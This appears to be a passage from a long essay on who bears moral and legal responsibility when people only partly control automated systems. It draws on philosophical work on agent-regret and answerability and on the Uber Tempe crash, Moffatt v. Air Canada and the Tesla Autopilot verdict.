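This last reply is persuasive, but it weakens the case for the machine. If it is unfair to blame anyone for how they resolve a tragic choice, a doctor who makes the choice herself does not need a machine to make her blameless. The machine could still spare her the guilt and protect her from unfair blame, so Danaher's argument is mainly about how people feel and are treated.

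Danaher's argument could also help people hide their part in a decision, which is the agency laundering described earlier. He answers that nothing of value is lost if no one should have been responsible anyway. That answer works only if we know the choice was tragic, and we often rely on the person who wants to hide to describe it. Danaher recognises the danger and wants open discussion before anyone delegates a choice, including about whether it is tragic.

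Another objection is that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore. Researchers found that a risk score like those used in American courts can't satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once. A programmer has to write down the compromise, which a judge can leave vague. Danaher concedes that some systems have this effect, but replies that designers can build others that are as opaque as a human mind, and he thinks this would sometimes be better.

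That answer has serious drawbacks. A program that opaque would fail the tracing condition for meaningful human control. It would spare a nurse some painful knowledge, but she couldn't tell whether a strange ranking reflected a hard choice or an error, which would make mistakes harder to catch. It might be better for a hospital committee to set the priorities openly, so that no nurse has to make the choice alone at night. The committee's members would then bear some of the burden that Danaher hoped to remove.

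### When coworkers suspect avoidance

Someone who hands part of her work to a machine may also seem to be avoiding responsibility when she isn't. In *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, Wu and Jiao (2026) surveyed 375 employees of Chinese companies that used AI widely. Each rated how much one coworker worked with AI, and later said why they thought the coworker did so and how much they had helped that person. The more the coworker seemed to work with AI, the more respondents agreed that the coworker did it to reduce their own responsibility for bad results (a correlation of 0.60), and the less respondents said they had helped (−0.53).

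A survey like this can't show which came first. People who already dislike a coworker may be quicker to suspect him of avoiding responsibility and less willing to help him, although Wu and Jiao adjusted for how well the two got on. So they ran an experiment in which 320 employees read about a coworker who used AI either often or rarely. Frequent use made participants more inclined to think he was avoiding responsibility and, depending on the analysis, between half a point and one point less willing to help him on a five-point scale.

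Frequent use raised more suspicion when he and the AI worked closely together. It raised the rating for avoiding responsibility by about 0.4 points when their tasks were largely separate, and by about 1.3 points when the AI's results shaped his judgements and his input shaped the AI's results. A person's own contribution is hardest to see in this second kind of work, which is joint human-machine activity. A nurse who works closely with a program because her hospital requires it could face the same suspicion, although Wu and Jiao suggest that coworkers may be less suspicious if the employer has clearly authorised the AI and decided who is responsible for what.

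Participants also thought Zhang San was lazy. Wu and Jiao conclude that suspected avoidance of responsibility explains more of the drop in coworkers' help than suspected laziness does. Their estimates of the two effects are 0.225 and 0.187, but the margins of error overlap widely, so the study doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

The study does not address why people use AI, but it suggests that trying to distance oneself from responsibility by using a machine can backfire, because coworkers may blame the person more and help her less. If they stop checking on her patients, she will have even less control the next night.

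### How could researchers measure distancing?

Direct measurements of distancing after a loss of control are hard to find. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 experiments and other empirical studies of people working with AI. The studies most often examined performance, followed by trust, explanations, decision-making and how teams work. This suggests that few researchers have made distancing their subject, though some may have measured it as part of other work, such as a study of trust that recorded whether people stopped using a machine.

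The studies in this section come close to answering this question but do not settle it. Gall and Stanton recorded how often players went along with their artificial teammate, and acceptances made up only about 21% of 8,195 responses. The rest included ignored suggestions, rejected suggestions and cases in which the player took over an aircraft. A player who ignored a suggestion in a 40-second round may have been busy, and players could steer the aircraft themselves throughout. Verhagen and colleagues measured people taking decisions back, but did not study what people do after they lose control and someone dies. The claim that people distance themselves *because* they lacked control is therefore still an inference from theories about moral disengagement and from what is known about soldiers.

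Researchers could use a simulator to test whether people distance themselves because they are held answerable without having control. Half the operators would keep a working override and half would lose it partway through, and some in each group would see a patient harmed. If the explanation is right, distancing should be strongest among operators who lost the override and saw a patient harmed. To measure distancing, the researchers could record how often operators say "we" about the machine, whether they describe the patient as a person or a case number, whether they later ignore good recommendations, and whether they sign up for another session.

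They would also need to ask people what they were thinking. Devitt proposes interview questions, such as when during a decision the operator felt responsible, when she did not, and exactly when the feeling stopped. The answers could help distinguish cases that look the same from outside. For example, a nurse who asks for a transfer after a patient's death may be distancing herself from her role, but she may also be grieving or have concluded that no one could do the job safely.

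## Should people take responsibility for a machine they could not control?

A person who was not to blame for a death can also take responsibility for it rather than distance herself from it. Taking responsibility in this sense means answering for an outcome and bearing its costs without having been blameworthy for it. Boll (2024) notes in *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility* that philosophers have asked whether people can do this for things including accidents, other people's actions, historical injustices and the results of AI.

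Much of the debate goes back to an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed runs over a child who darts out in front of him. Williams thought we would expect the driver to feel something like self-reproach, which he called "agent-regret". A passenger might be just as sad about the death, but only the driver has to live with the thought that he killed a child. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes the feeling as distress about the bad consequences of acts for which we are causally but not morally responsible, and asks whether it is rational. Since the driver is not guilty, any argument that his agent-regret is rational has to rest on something other than guilt.

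When a machine is in control, it is harder to say who is in the lorry driver's position. He steered the lorry, but a passenger in a driverless taxi only chose a destination and got in. If the taxi hits a child, she might compare herself to the lorry driver or to someone sitting beside him. Zhai and colleagues found that onlookers hold her more responsible than a passenger in an ordinary taxi, but we can't tell from their ratings what she ought to feel or do.

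### Luck and the control condition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* states the general principle behind the control condition, which is that people can be morally judged only to the extent that what they are judged for depends on factors they control. So if two people differ only in things neither controlled, we should not judge them differently.

In *Moral Luck*, Thomas Nagel points out that we often judge people for things that depended significantly on factors beyond their control, which he calls "moral luck". Suppose a lorry driver neglected to have his brakes checked. If no child runs out, he has little to reproach himself for. If a child does run out and his negligence contributes to the child's death, he will blame himself for killing someone, although he was equally careless in both cases. A driver who did nothing wrong is not an example of moral luck, because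 Nagel thinks he will feel terrible but has no reason to reproach himself.

In cases of negligence, Nagel suggests, our judgements seem to follow a rough pattern:

culpability = fault × seriousness of the outcome.

Under the formula, someone with no fault has no culpability, however terrible the outcome. But the formula can't be exact, because it would also clear a drunk driver who happens to hit no one. Nagel thinks people still blame that driver, though much less than if he had killed a pedestrian.

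Luck of this kind is common when people supervise a machine that rarely fails. If the triage program makes a dangerous mistake on 1 in 10,000 patients, as we assumed earlier, 250 nurses with 40 patients each will together encounter an average of one such mistake per night. Suppose all 250 are equally quick to move on from a patient who looks unwell. One of them loses a patient and may be blamed for his death, though she was no more careless than the other 249, who had no such mistake to catch.

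Nagel thinks we find both the principle and the judgements that conflict with it compelling, and that we have no satisfactory solution. He does not conclude that we should stop blaming the unlucky, or that control doesn't matter. But someone who sticks to the principle and judges all 250 nurses alike can still think the unlucky one has something to do that the others don't, since only she has a family to face.

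### Being responsible and becoming responsible

In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, Enoch (2011) agrees with Williams that agent-regret is often appropriate, but denies that it directly shows who is responsible. He thinks it points to a moral duty to *take* responsibility. Duties often depend on luck. Someone who happens to be passing when a child falls into a pond has a duty to help that people elsewhere do not have. Enoch can therefore say that the lorry driver has special duties without saying that bad luck made him more blameworthy.

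People cannot take responsibility for everything. No one alive today can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves by saying they are. At the other extreme, a person is already responsible for her own actions, whether or not she admits it. Enoch calls the area between these extremes "penumbral agency". It may include the actions of one's country or young children, and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own actions. We are not responsible for these things, but we can become responsible for them by taking responsibility, and we may have a duty to do so.

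A program's ranking of patients is presumably in the penumbra of the hospital's agency, because the hospital chose the program and set it up. The ranking is further from the agency of a nurse who is given the list at the start of her shift, though what she does with the list is her own action.

In *Moral Entanglement*, Goetze (2021) discusses vicarious responsibility, as when a parent who is not to blame still seems required to do something about what her child has done. In such cases, "taking responsibility" can mean accepting fault, assuming obligations or fulfilling them. If a boy breaks a neighbour's window, his mother might say that she should have been watching him, promise to pay, or actually pay. Goetze connects these responses to degrees of "moral entanglement", the extent to which a person's identity and agency are bound up with what happened. On this view, an engineer who spent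 five years building a triage program is probably more entangled in its mistakes than an agency nurse who first saw the program on the evening it made them.

### Can someone become responsible at will?

Champagne and Tonkens propose that a senior military commander should accept in advance, as a condition of her rank, blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do. They call this a "blank check" and compare it to a patient accepting the risks of an operation by consenting to it.

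Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that no one can make herself blameworthy by declaring that she is. Blame fits only people who are at fault. If the commander was at fault, blame is fitting without her declaration. If she was not, her declaration cannot make blame fitting, just as we can't fittingly hate someone merely because she has declared that she deserves it.

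Under strict liability, the law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault. But Kiener notes that it mostly does so for minor offences that carry little stigma, and usually holds liable those who gain most from the danger. Neither condition holds for a commander whose robot shoots surrendering soldiers. Making her take responsibility would be fairer if she were free to refuse, but more freedom to refuse would also make it less certain that anyone takes responsibility.

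Kiener thinks a person can instead make herself *answerable*, which means obliged to explain the harm to those entitled to ask. Further obligations may follow, such as apologising, checking on the people harmed, and taking precautions against a repeat. She takes this on by communicating that she intends to, before or after the harm. Kiener's main argument compares this to promising:

1. According to the philosopher David Owens, we have the power to make promises because it serves the interests of both sides. One person gains a say over what another is obliged to do, and the other is able to give her that.
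2. People who have been harmed have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, not only in getting one. It marks the harm as more than a natural misfortune, and they can decide whether to insist on the explanation or let it go.
3. People who were involved have an interest in being able to meet this need. By doing so they can comfort the victims and act generously.
4. So anyone who accepts this account of promising should also accept that people have the power to make themselves answerable.

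Kiener rejects the objection that if victims need an explanation badly enough, someone must already be obliged to give it. He replies that wanting someone to have an obligation does not create one. However much a man wishes that his neighbour were obliged to paint his house, the neighbour is not. Kiener grants that a strong need for the explanation itself might oblige someone to help, but he doubts that it could create a duty to apologise, since someone who tries to apologise without being responsible only expresses regret.

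The power to take responsibility belongs only to people who helped to develop or use the machine. A stranger who claimed responsibility could explain nothing, and the victims might feel insulted. Kiener also admits that the power may only narrow the responsibility gap, because people are free not to use it. He thinks taking responsibility can be obligatory if the harm is severe and no one else could do it meaningfully. Refusing would then humiliate the victims, and he quotes Adam Smith, who called making no apology or atonement "the highest brutality". Employers could also make answerability a condition of certain jobs.

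*Strict Moral Answerability*, a later paper by Kiener, argues that Williams's lorry driver is morally responsible for the accident despite being faultless. Kiener means that the driver must answer for it, not that the driver deserves blame. *Strict Liability and Strict Responsibility* (Duff, 2024) draws a similar distinction in criminal law, where a person is responsible if called to answer for an offence, but liable only if she then has no defence. If Kiener is right about the driver, the driver is responsible without having to declare it. The power to take responsibility would then matter more for people less closely connected to the harm, such as the developer of a program.

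### Lending a machine the right to act

Kiener's power works only if someone chooses to take responsibility. In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) try to settle who is responsible before the machine starts. They argue that a person's right to act without interference depends on her duty to respect the same right in others. Machines cannot recognise that duty, so they have no such right of their own. A machine can act only on a right that its user lends it, much as a data analyst works on the authority of the manager who hired her, and the user is therefore responsible from the beginning.

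If no one was careless, the user's responsibility is limited. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke compare the user to a passer-by who helps an old man load furniture into a car and later learns that the man was stealing it. The passer-by has to answer for what he freely chose to do, but not for theft. If the manufacturer was careless, it is responsible and there is no gap.

On this view, the odds of an accident are irrelevant to responsibility. Holidaymakers know that their plane might crash but are not responsible if it does, so foreseeing a risk cannot be what makes a user responsible. A low error rate does not excuse anyone either, since an employee who makes fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible for a wrong she commits. This is meant as a reply to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who treat harm from an acceptably safe machine as an accident. But the employee example depends on her having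 done something wrong, and whether the user of a safe machine has done anything wrong is the point in dispute.

It is also unclear what kind of responsibility the user has to take. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke say they mean being open to blame or punishment, yet the man who helped with the furniture seems to owe an explanation and perhaps compensation. If blame requires fault, a faultless user cannot become blameworthy by lending a machine her right to act. But lending it that right can explain why she, rather than a bystander, should help to put things right.

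They also allow that the user may be a company or a state, and they identify users as those who employ the machine for their own aims. The program in the emergency department puts patients in order for the hospital, on the hospital's authority. By this test, the hospital is the program's main user, and the nurse is someone the hospital has assigned to work with the program.

### What carries over from acting with other people

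In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg argues that one person can be fully blameworthy for what another freely does. In his example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead, so he tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer expects this to lead to Mouzone's death with a probability of 0.8. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he decides to kill Mouzone and does. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer fires the gun himself, with the same chance of success.

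He thinks Stringer is equally responsible for the killing in both cases. Each time, Stringer directly controls what he does, whether speaking or pulling a trigger, and he intends, foresees and causes the death. This holds even if Stringer does not threaten Omar, deceive him or give him orders.

If a person can be responsible for a choice they led another adult to make freely, they can also be responsible for a choice made by a machine they deployed. An officer who sends out an autonomous weapon intending it to kill prisoners could not excuse herself by saying that the weapon chose the targets. Sparrow's worry about punishing officers for choices they did not control is stronger when the officer neither wanted nor expected the killing.

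Other features of human joint action do not carry over to machines. Omar is also fully blameworthy, but Blomberg says a gun is not morally responsible for anything, and the same is plausibly true of a triage program. He also suggests that conspirators who each intend the whole crime can each be to blame for all of it, including what the others did. The nurse never intended the man's death, so she cannot be to blame for the ranking on that basis. Blomberg thinks people can also be blameworthy, though not fully, for wrongdoing that they recklessly or negligently cause others to commit. That might extend to a manager who ignored warnings about the program, but not to anyone who took proper care.

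### When the person with the least power steps forward

A duty to take responsibility may fall on whoever is least able to refuse it. Kiener thinks that taking responsibility is more valuable the closer a person was to the harm, and that end users are usually closer than programmers. The nurse stood in front of the man, and his family know her face but have probably never heard of the developer. The nurse may also feel obliged to take responsibility when her manager does not, and expectations of women or junior staff could add to the pressure. Entering a moral crumple zone voluntarily would not make it any fairer to her.

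Kiener has a partial reply, because he also counts how important each person's contribution was, and by that measure the developers may come first. Being answerable also does not imply being to blame, but meeting an angry family is a burden even without blame, so it matters who has to do it. A hospital could give the duty to someone in a senior post who has the authority to find out what happened.

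Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke add that holding users responsible will make them choose safer machines, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. This could work for a hospital buying software, but the nurse did not choose the program. They note that holding users responsible would be absurd under a proposal to make self-driving cars compulsory, since the state would have imposed the choice on them. The same reasoning applies to an employee whose hospital requires her to use a program.

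The objection therefore defeats any rule that makes the nearest person answer for everything. It is weaker against a duty to answer for one's own part, as long as people with more control must answer for more.

### Taking responsibility when it costs nothing

An executive who says "I take full responsibility", keeps his job and leaves the program unchanged seems not to have taken any responsibility. Because Kiener separates answerability from blame and punishment, he may appear to make it too easy to take responsibility with such a statement.

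Like making a promise, taking responsibility requires no effort until one has to follow through. In Goetze's terms, the executive has assumed obligations without fulfilling them, so the family can now complain that he has broken a commitment. But the complaint has force only if he committed himself to something definite, such as explaining the ranking by a certain date.

Even a full explanation may demand little of the person who gives it if they have nothing to fear from the response. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant use the term "vulnerability gap" for a related problem. Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap*, which describes a doctoral project they supervise, explains the term as a critical imbalance in people's interactions with AI that disadvantages the people the technology affects. For example, a patient can die because of a program's bad ranking, but the program has nothing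 to lose.

This suggests why an answer from a person can mean more than an explanation printed by a machine. When the nurse meets the family, they can disbelieve her, shout at her or refuse to forgive her, and this will affect her. A manager who only sends a letter largely avoids that exposure. The nurse is already more vulnerable than her managers, which is a reason to bring the people who control the system face to face with those it harmed. It does not follow that she should expose herself further or that anyone has to suffer.

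### When an apology ends the inquiry

Taking responsibility can also be a way to stop people asking questions. A hospital might apologise quickly and in general terms so that no one asks who approved the countersignature rule, and a company might do the same. Kiener worries that people with no connection to the harm could divert attention from those who should answer for it, but people with a close connection could do so too.

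On his account, such an apology fails by its own standard, because a person who has made herself answerable owes an explanation. She also cannot decide when she has said enough, since only the people harmed can release her. Kiener adds in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* that whether someone deserves blame depends on the quality of her answer, such as whether she has a justification or an excuse. Becoming answerable therefore does not settle whether she is to blame.

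This reply leaves a problem if the family is exhausted and tells the hospital that they do not want to hear any more. They can release the hospital from explaining the death to them, but not from finding out what went wrong, because the next patient faces the same program. Kiener also thinks that when many people were involved, someone who takes responsibility gives victims a definite person to turn to. That helps only if that person can get answers from the others; otherwise, she mainly protects them from having to give any.

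### What the nurse owes, and what she is owed

Whether or not the nurse with partial control was negligent, she owes the man's family an honest account of what she saw, what the list showed and what she did, including that she noticed he looked unwell and went on to the next name. She can't explain why the program ranked him low, and she shouldn't guess.

If she was negligent, she should apologise for not going back to him. That would be admitting fault, which is different from taking responsibility without it. If she wasn't, she can say how sorry she is and may choose to answer for her part in the night's events. On Kiener's view, this would be generous rather than obligatory as long as the hospital can answer. She should not tell the family it was all her fault, because that would be untrue and would hide what other people did.

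The family may be angry with her anyway. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims can make sense of harm for which no one is justly responsible, and gives reactive attitudes such as resentment an important role. She can listen to their anger without agreeing that she deserves it.

The hospital owes her someone senior who will answer for the program and the countersignature rule, and sit beside her when she meets the family. It should let her speak truthfully without punishment and tell her what it knew about earlier errors. It also owes her a decent response to her distress. Wojtowicz argues in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* that we need better ways to respond to people who have harmed others through no fault of their own. We should recognise, without blaming them, that people understand themselves partly through what they have done, on this view. If her manager says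 only that she did nothing wrong, he may be right and still not address what troubles her, that she was the one who walked past.

The company that made the program owes her the facts that only it can supply: why the program ranked the man low, how often it had made the same mistake, and whether anyone at the company knew. If the company can't explain the ranking, it should tell her so. Otherwise she may keep searching her memory of that night for a mistake she didn't make.

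## How do courts, laws and companies assign responsibility when control was incomplete?

Courts can hold people and companies responsible for what a machine does, whether or not they accept that responsibility. A criminal court decides whether prosecutors have proved an offence, which usually involves some fault. A civil court decides who must compensate the victim, and that can be someone who did nothing wrong. Accident investigators try to work out how to prevent the next accident. None of them settles who is morally to blame, but we can compare whom the courts punish or order to pay with how much control each person had.

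### The crash in Tempe

The self-driving Uber crash described earlier killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took 20 months to establish who could have prevented the death. It published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

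Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the crash. When the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg, and could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up only about a second before the impact. Her lawyer said in court that she had been "monitoring the system in the car", according to 12News' *Backup driver of self-driving Uber car takes plea deal for fatal crash* (2023). She had told investigators that she was using the tablet operators used to communicate with the system, but the tablet's records showed no alerts or entries just before the crash.

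She also told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", as Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports. NTSB investigators who went there at night found that the streetlights lit the crossing point well enough, although the road looks very dark in the published video.

Uber had more control than Vasquez, and had it for much longer. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators occasionally met people crossing outside a crosswalk, yet the software could not predict that a pedestrian would do this. It classified Herzberg variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it never correctly predicted her path. When it finally detected an imminent collision, it delayed braking for one second in case the alarm was false and to let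 the operator take over. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard when doing so could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might have interfered with Uber's. About five months before the crash, the company had gone from two operators per car to one. It filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. These decisions left Herzberg's safety dependent on one person's attention, and the NTSB notes that research consistently finds people "very poor" at watching automation for failures.

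The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the failure of the operator, Vasquez, to monitor the road and the system. Among the contributing factors it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and its failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. All six of its recommendations went to organisations. The NTSB does not assign fault, so these findings do not rank the parties by blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in a civil suit for damages over the same accident.

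Prosecutors reached a decision about Uber before the NTSB had finished its investigation. The Maricopa County prosecutors had previously worked with the company, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a short letter in March, Polk (2019) wrote, without giving reasons, that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She sent the case back for further review and recommended that an expert establish what someone in the driver's seat should have seen.

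In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona soon after the crash.

| | What they could control | What followed |
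|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Whether she watched the road and braked | A guilty plea and three years' probation |
| Uber | The software, the Volvo's brakes, the number of operators and the checks on them | No charges, and a settlement with the family |
| Arizona | Whether companies needed approval to test on its roads | Two safety recommendations |

At the plea hearing, the prosecutor said that Uber had relied on Vasquez to be its "eyes and ears". Vasquez's lawyer replied, "There's responsibility involving everybody here," and named the state government, Uber, his client and Herzberg. Both statements can be true, because Uber's reliance gave Vasquez a duty to watch the road, but relying on her was not necessarily a reasonable way to keep people safe.

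*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect a backup driver to respond instantly. That is a good question about drivers who were watching the road, like one version of Robyn in the study by Beckers and colleagues. Vasquez would have had to respond instantly only because she had not been watching. She knew that her job was to catch the mistakes of an unfinished system, and looking at a phone is easier to avoid than daydreaming.

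Her conviction therefore fits fairly well with how much control she had. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. She pleaded guilty to creating a risk, which she could control, rather than to homicide, the original charge. She also had too much control to be a pure example of a moral crumple zone.

The outcome for Uber is harder to defend. The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of complacency, so Uber could have expected some operators to stop watching. People at the company removed the second operator, and supervisors rarely checked on the remaining one. Prosecutors may have had good legal reasons not to charge Uber, since proving a crime takes more than showing bad management. But if those reasons concerned what they could prove, we can infer little from the decision about how much blame Uber's managers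 deserved, and charging them would not have made Vasquez any less guilty.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A chatbot on Air Canada's website misled a customer, and there was no human operator, such as a safety driver, for the airline to blame. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to the real policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36, applied for the reduction, and spent months trying to get a partial refund.

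In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The case is famous for that idea, but the phrase is Rivers's description of Air Canada's argument.

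Taken literally, Air Canada's argument would have freed it from liability for whatever its human staff told customers, not just for what its chatbot said. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy by following the link, so it tried to pass responsibility to its customer as well as its chatbot.

Rivers rejected both arguments. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another, and should not have had to check one against the other.

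Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal could hold Air Canada liable only if it also found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it had failed to take reasonable care, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. Rivers found all of this. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might still have to accept the chatbot's words as its own, yet deny negligence.

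The reduced fares would have cost C$979.48 with taxes and charges, so the tribunal awarded the C$650.88 difference. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

Liability fell on the party with more control. Air Canada could decide what to put on its website, how to test it and whether to have a chatbot, while Moffatt could only read what the site displayed. But the case provides less guidance on unpredictable machines than its fame suggests, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. An employee may have written the reply in advance, in which case the mistake was an ordinary human one. The tribunal held the company negligent but did not find out who had written or approved the answer, so we can't tell whether any individual deserved blame. Other courts do not have to follow the decision, and neither side had a lawyer. Moffatt appeared alone,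 and an employee represented the airline.

### A dropped phone and Autopilot

In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to supervise it. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

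In a motion filed after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the crash was "entirely the doing of a driver" who had ignored or overridden every safety feature. The driver, McGee, was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention, and Tesla says he neither read nor followed its warnings.

None of this shows that McGee was the only person with any control. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three things the plaintiffs thought the car should have had:

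- limits on where a driver could use Autopilot, which would have ruled out that road
- a camera to check whether the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

Tesla replies that no car on sale in 2019 had all these features, and that no car could have prevented a crash at McGee's speed. The business groups behind the brief add that each feature has drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for no reason, and the car behind may hit it. Uber had a similar worry when it delayed its test car's braking. Both companies accepted less automatic braking in return for fewer false alarms, and relied on a driver to brake when the car didn't.

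The disagreement is partly about what would have happened with a different design. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee might have kept his eyes on the road, knowing that nothing else was controlling the car, or he might have reached for the phone anyway. The plaintiffs' experts thought that different features or warnings could have prevented the crash, which Tesla calls speculation. One of those experts was Mary Cummings, whose idea of the interface as a moral buffer was discussed earlier.

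Tesla could have known that drivers stop paying attention. About two years before McGee's crash, the NTSB responded to a fatal 2016 crash involving another Tesla by recommending that six manufacturers, including Tesla, develop better ways to detect whether a driver was engaged and to alert one who was not. The recommendation makes it hard to see McGee's inattention as something only he could have foreseen, though it doesn't prove that a camera would have saved Benavides Leon.

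Tesla also argues that a safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting countless others, and that holding manufacturers liable will discourage them from adding such features. If Autopilot does prevent more crashes than it causes, that would be a good reason to sell it, but it would not excuse leaving out an affordable safeguard that would have made it even safer. The owner of the machine in the earlier example was reckless for refusing a cheap repair, even if her machine was already safer than doing the work by hand. The two sides dispute whether the missing safeguards were cheap and effective in 2019.

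Tesla has had more success blaming drivers when the driver's side sued. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury decided Tesla was not to blame, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not chosen to use Autopilot and had no control over the car. That gives them a stronger claim to compensation than a drunk driver has, but it has no bearing on how well Tesla designed the system.

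In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July. The appeal court could still overturn the judgment or reduce the damages.

### What 33% of the fault means

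The jury's percentages divide the damages, but they don't measure how much each party is to blame. They have to add up to 100, as on the slider in the bank experiments, while blame has no fixed total. McGee can be fully to blame for driving without looking at the road, and Tesla can also be seriously to blame if it sold a car that made this too easy.

The jury's percentages of fault do not determine Tesla's total payment. Tesla's share of the compensation is about $42.3 million, which implies that the jury valued the total harm at roughly $128 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee, the driver, had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to CBT News.

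Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. In its motion, Tesla asked for no punitive damages, or at most an amount equal to the compensation. The table shows what Tesla would pay in each case if the compensation stayed the same.

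| Punitive damages | Amount | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| As the jury decided | $200 million | $242.3 million |
| Three times the compensation | $126.9 million | $169.2 million |
| Equal to the compensation | $42.3 million | $84.6 million |
| None | $0 | $42.3 million |

Only the last row follows the jury's division of fault. The others include punitive damages, which are where civil law comes closest to moral blame. Tesla quotes an earlier Florida ruling that allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only if it showed a "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". By that standard, the jury condemned Tesla more severely than its 33% share of the fault suggests.

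Whether Tesla deserved the punishment depends partly on what persuaded the jury. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers dwelt on Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving cars, on other accidents, and on the company's handling of data from the crash. Musk's predictions may be relevant to blame if they led drivers to trust Autopilot too much. But Tesla's handling of the data after the crash could not have affected McGee's driving. If it made the jurors angry enough to increase the award, part of the punishment was unrelated to Tesla's control over the crash.

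Awad and colleagues worried that juries would put too little pressure on manufacturers when a human driver had also made a mistake. This jury clearly did not do that, but one verdict does not show what juries usually do.

### Two rules for machines that act on their own

Courts apply general rules about negligence and defective products when a person lacked full control over a machine that caused harm. Legislators have also written rules specifically for machines that act without a person's approval. California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself.

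AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing in a civil lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule would have been an obvious answer to Air Canada's argument about its chatbot if the airline had made it in a Californian court in 2026.

The rule only stops defendants from arguing that the machine acted by itself. The plaintiff still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The manufacturer of Matthias's lift, for example, could still argue that no one could have predicted the executive's half-hour wait. Much of Matthias's argument can therefore still be made in court as a claim about foreseeability. The victim may still get no compensation for negligence if everyone took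 proper care.

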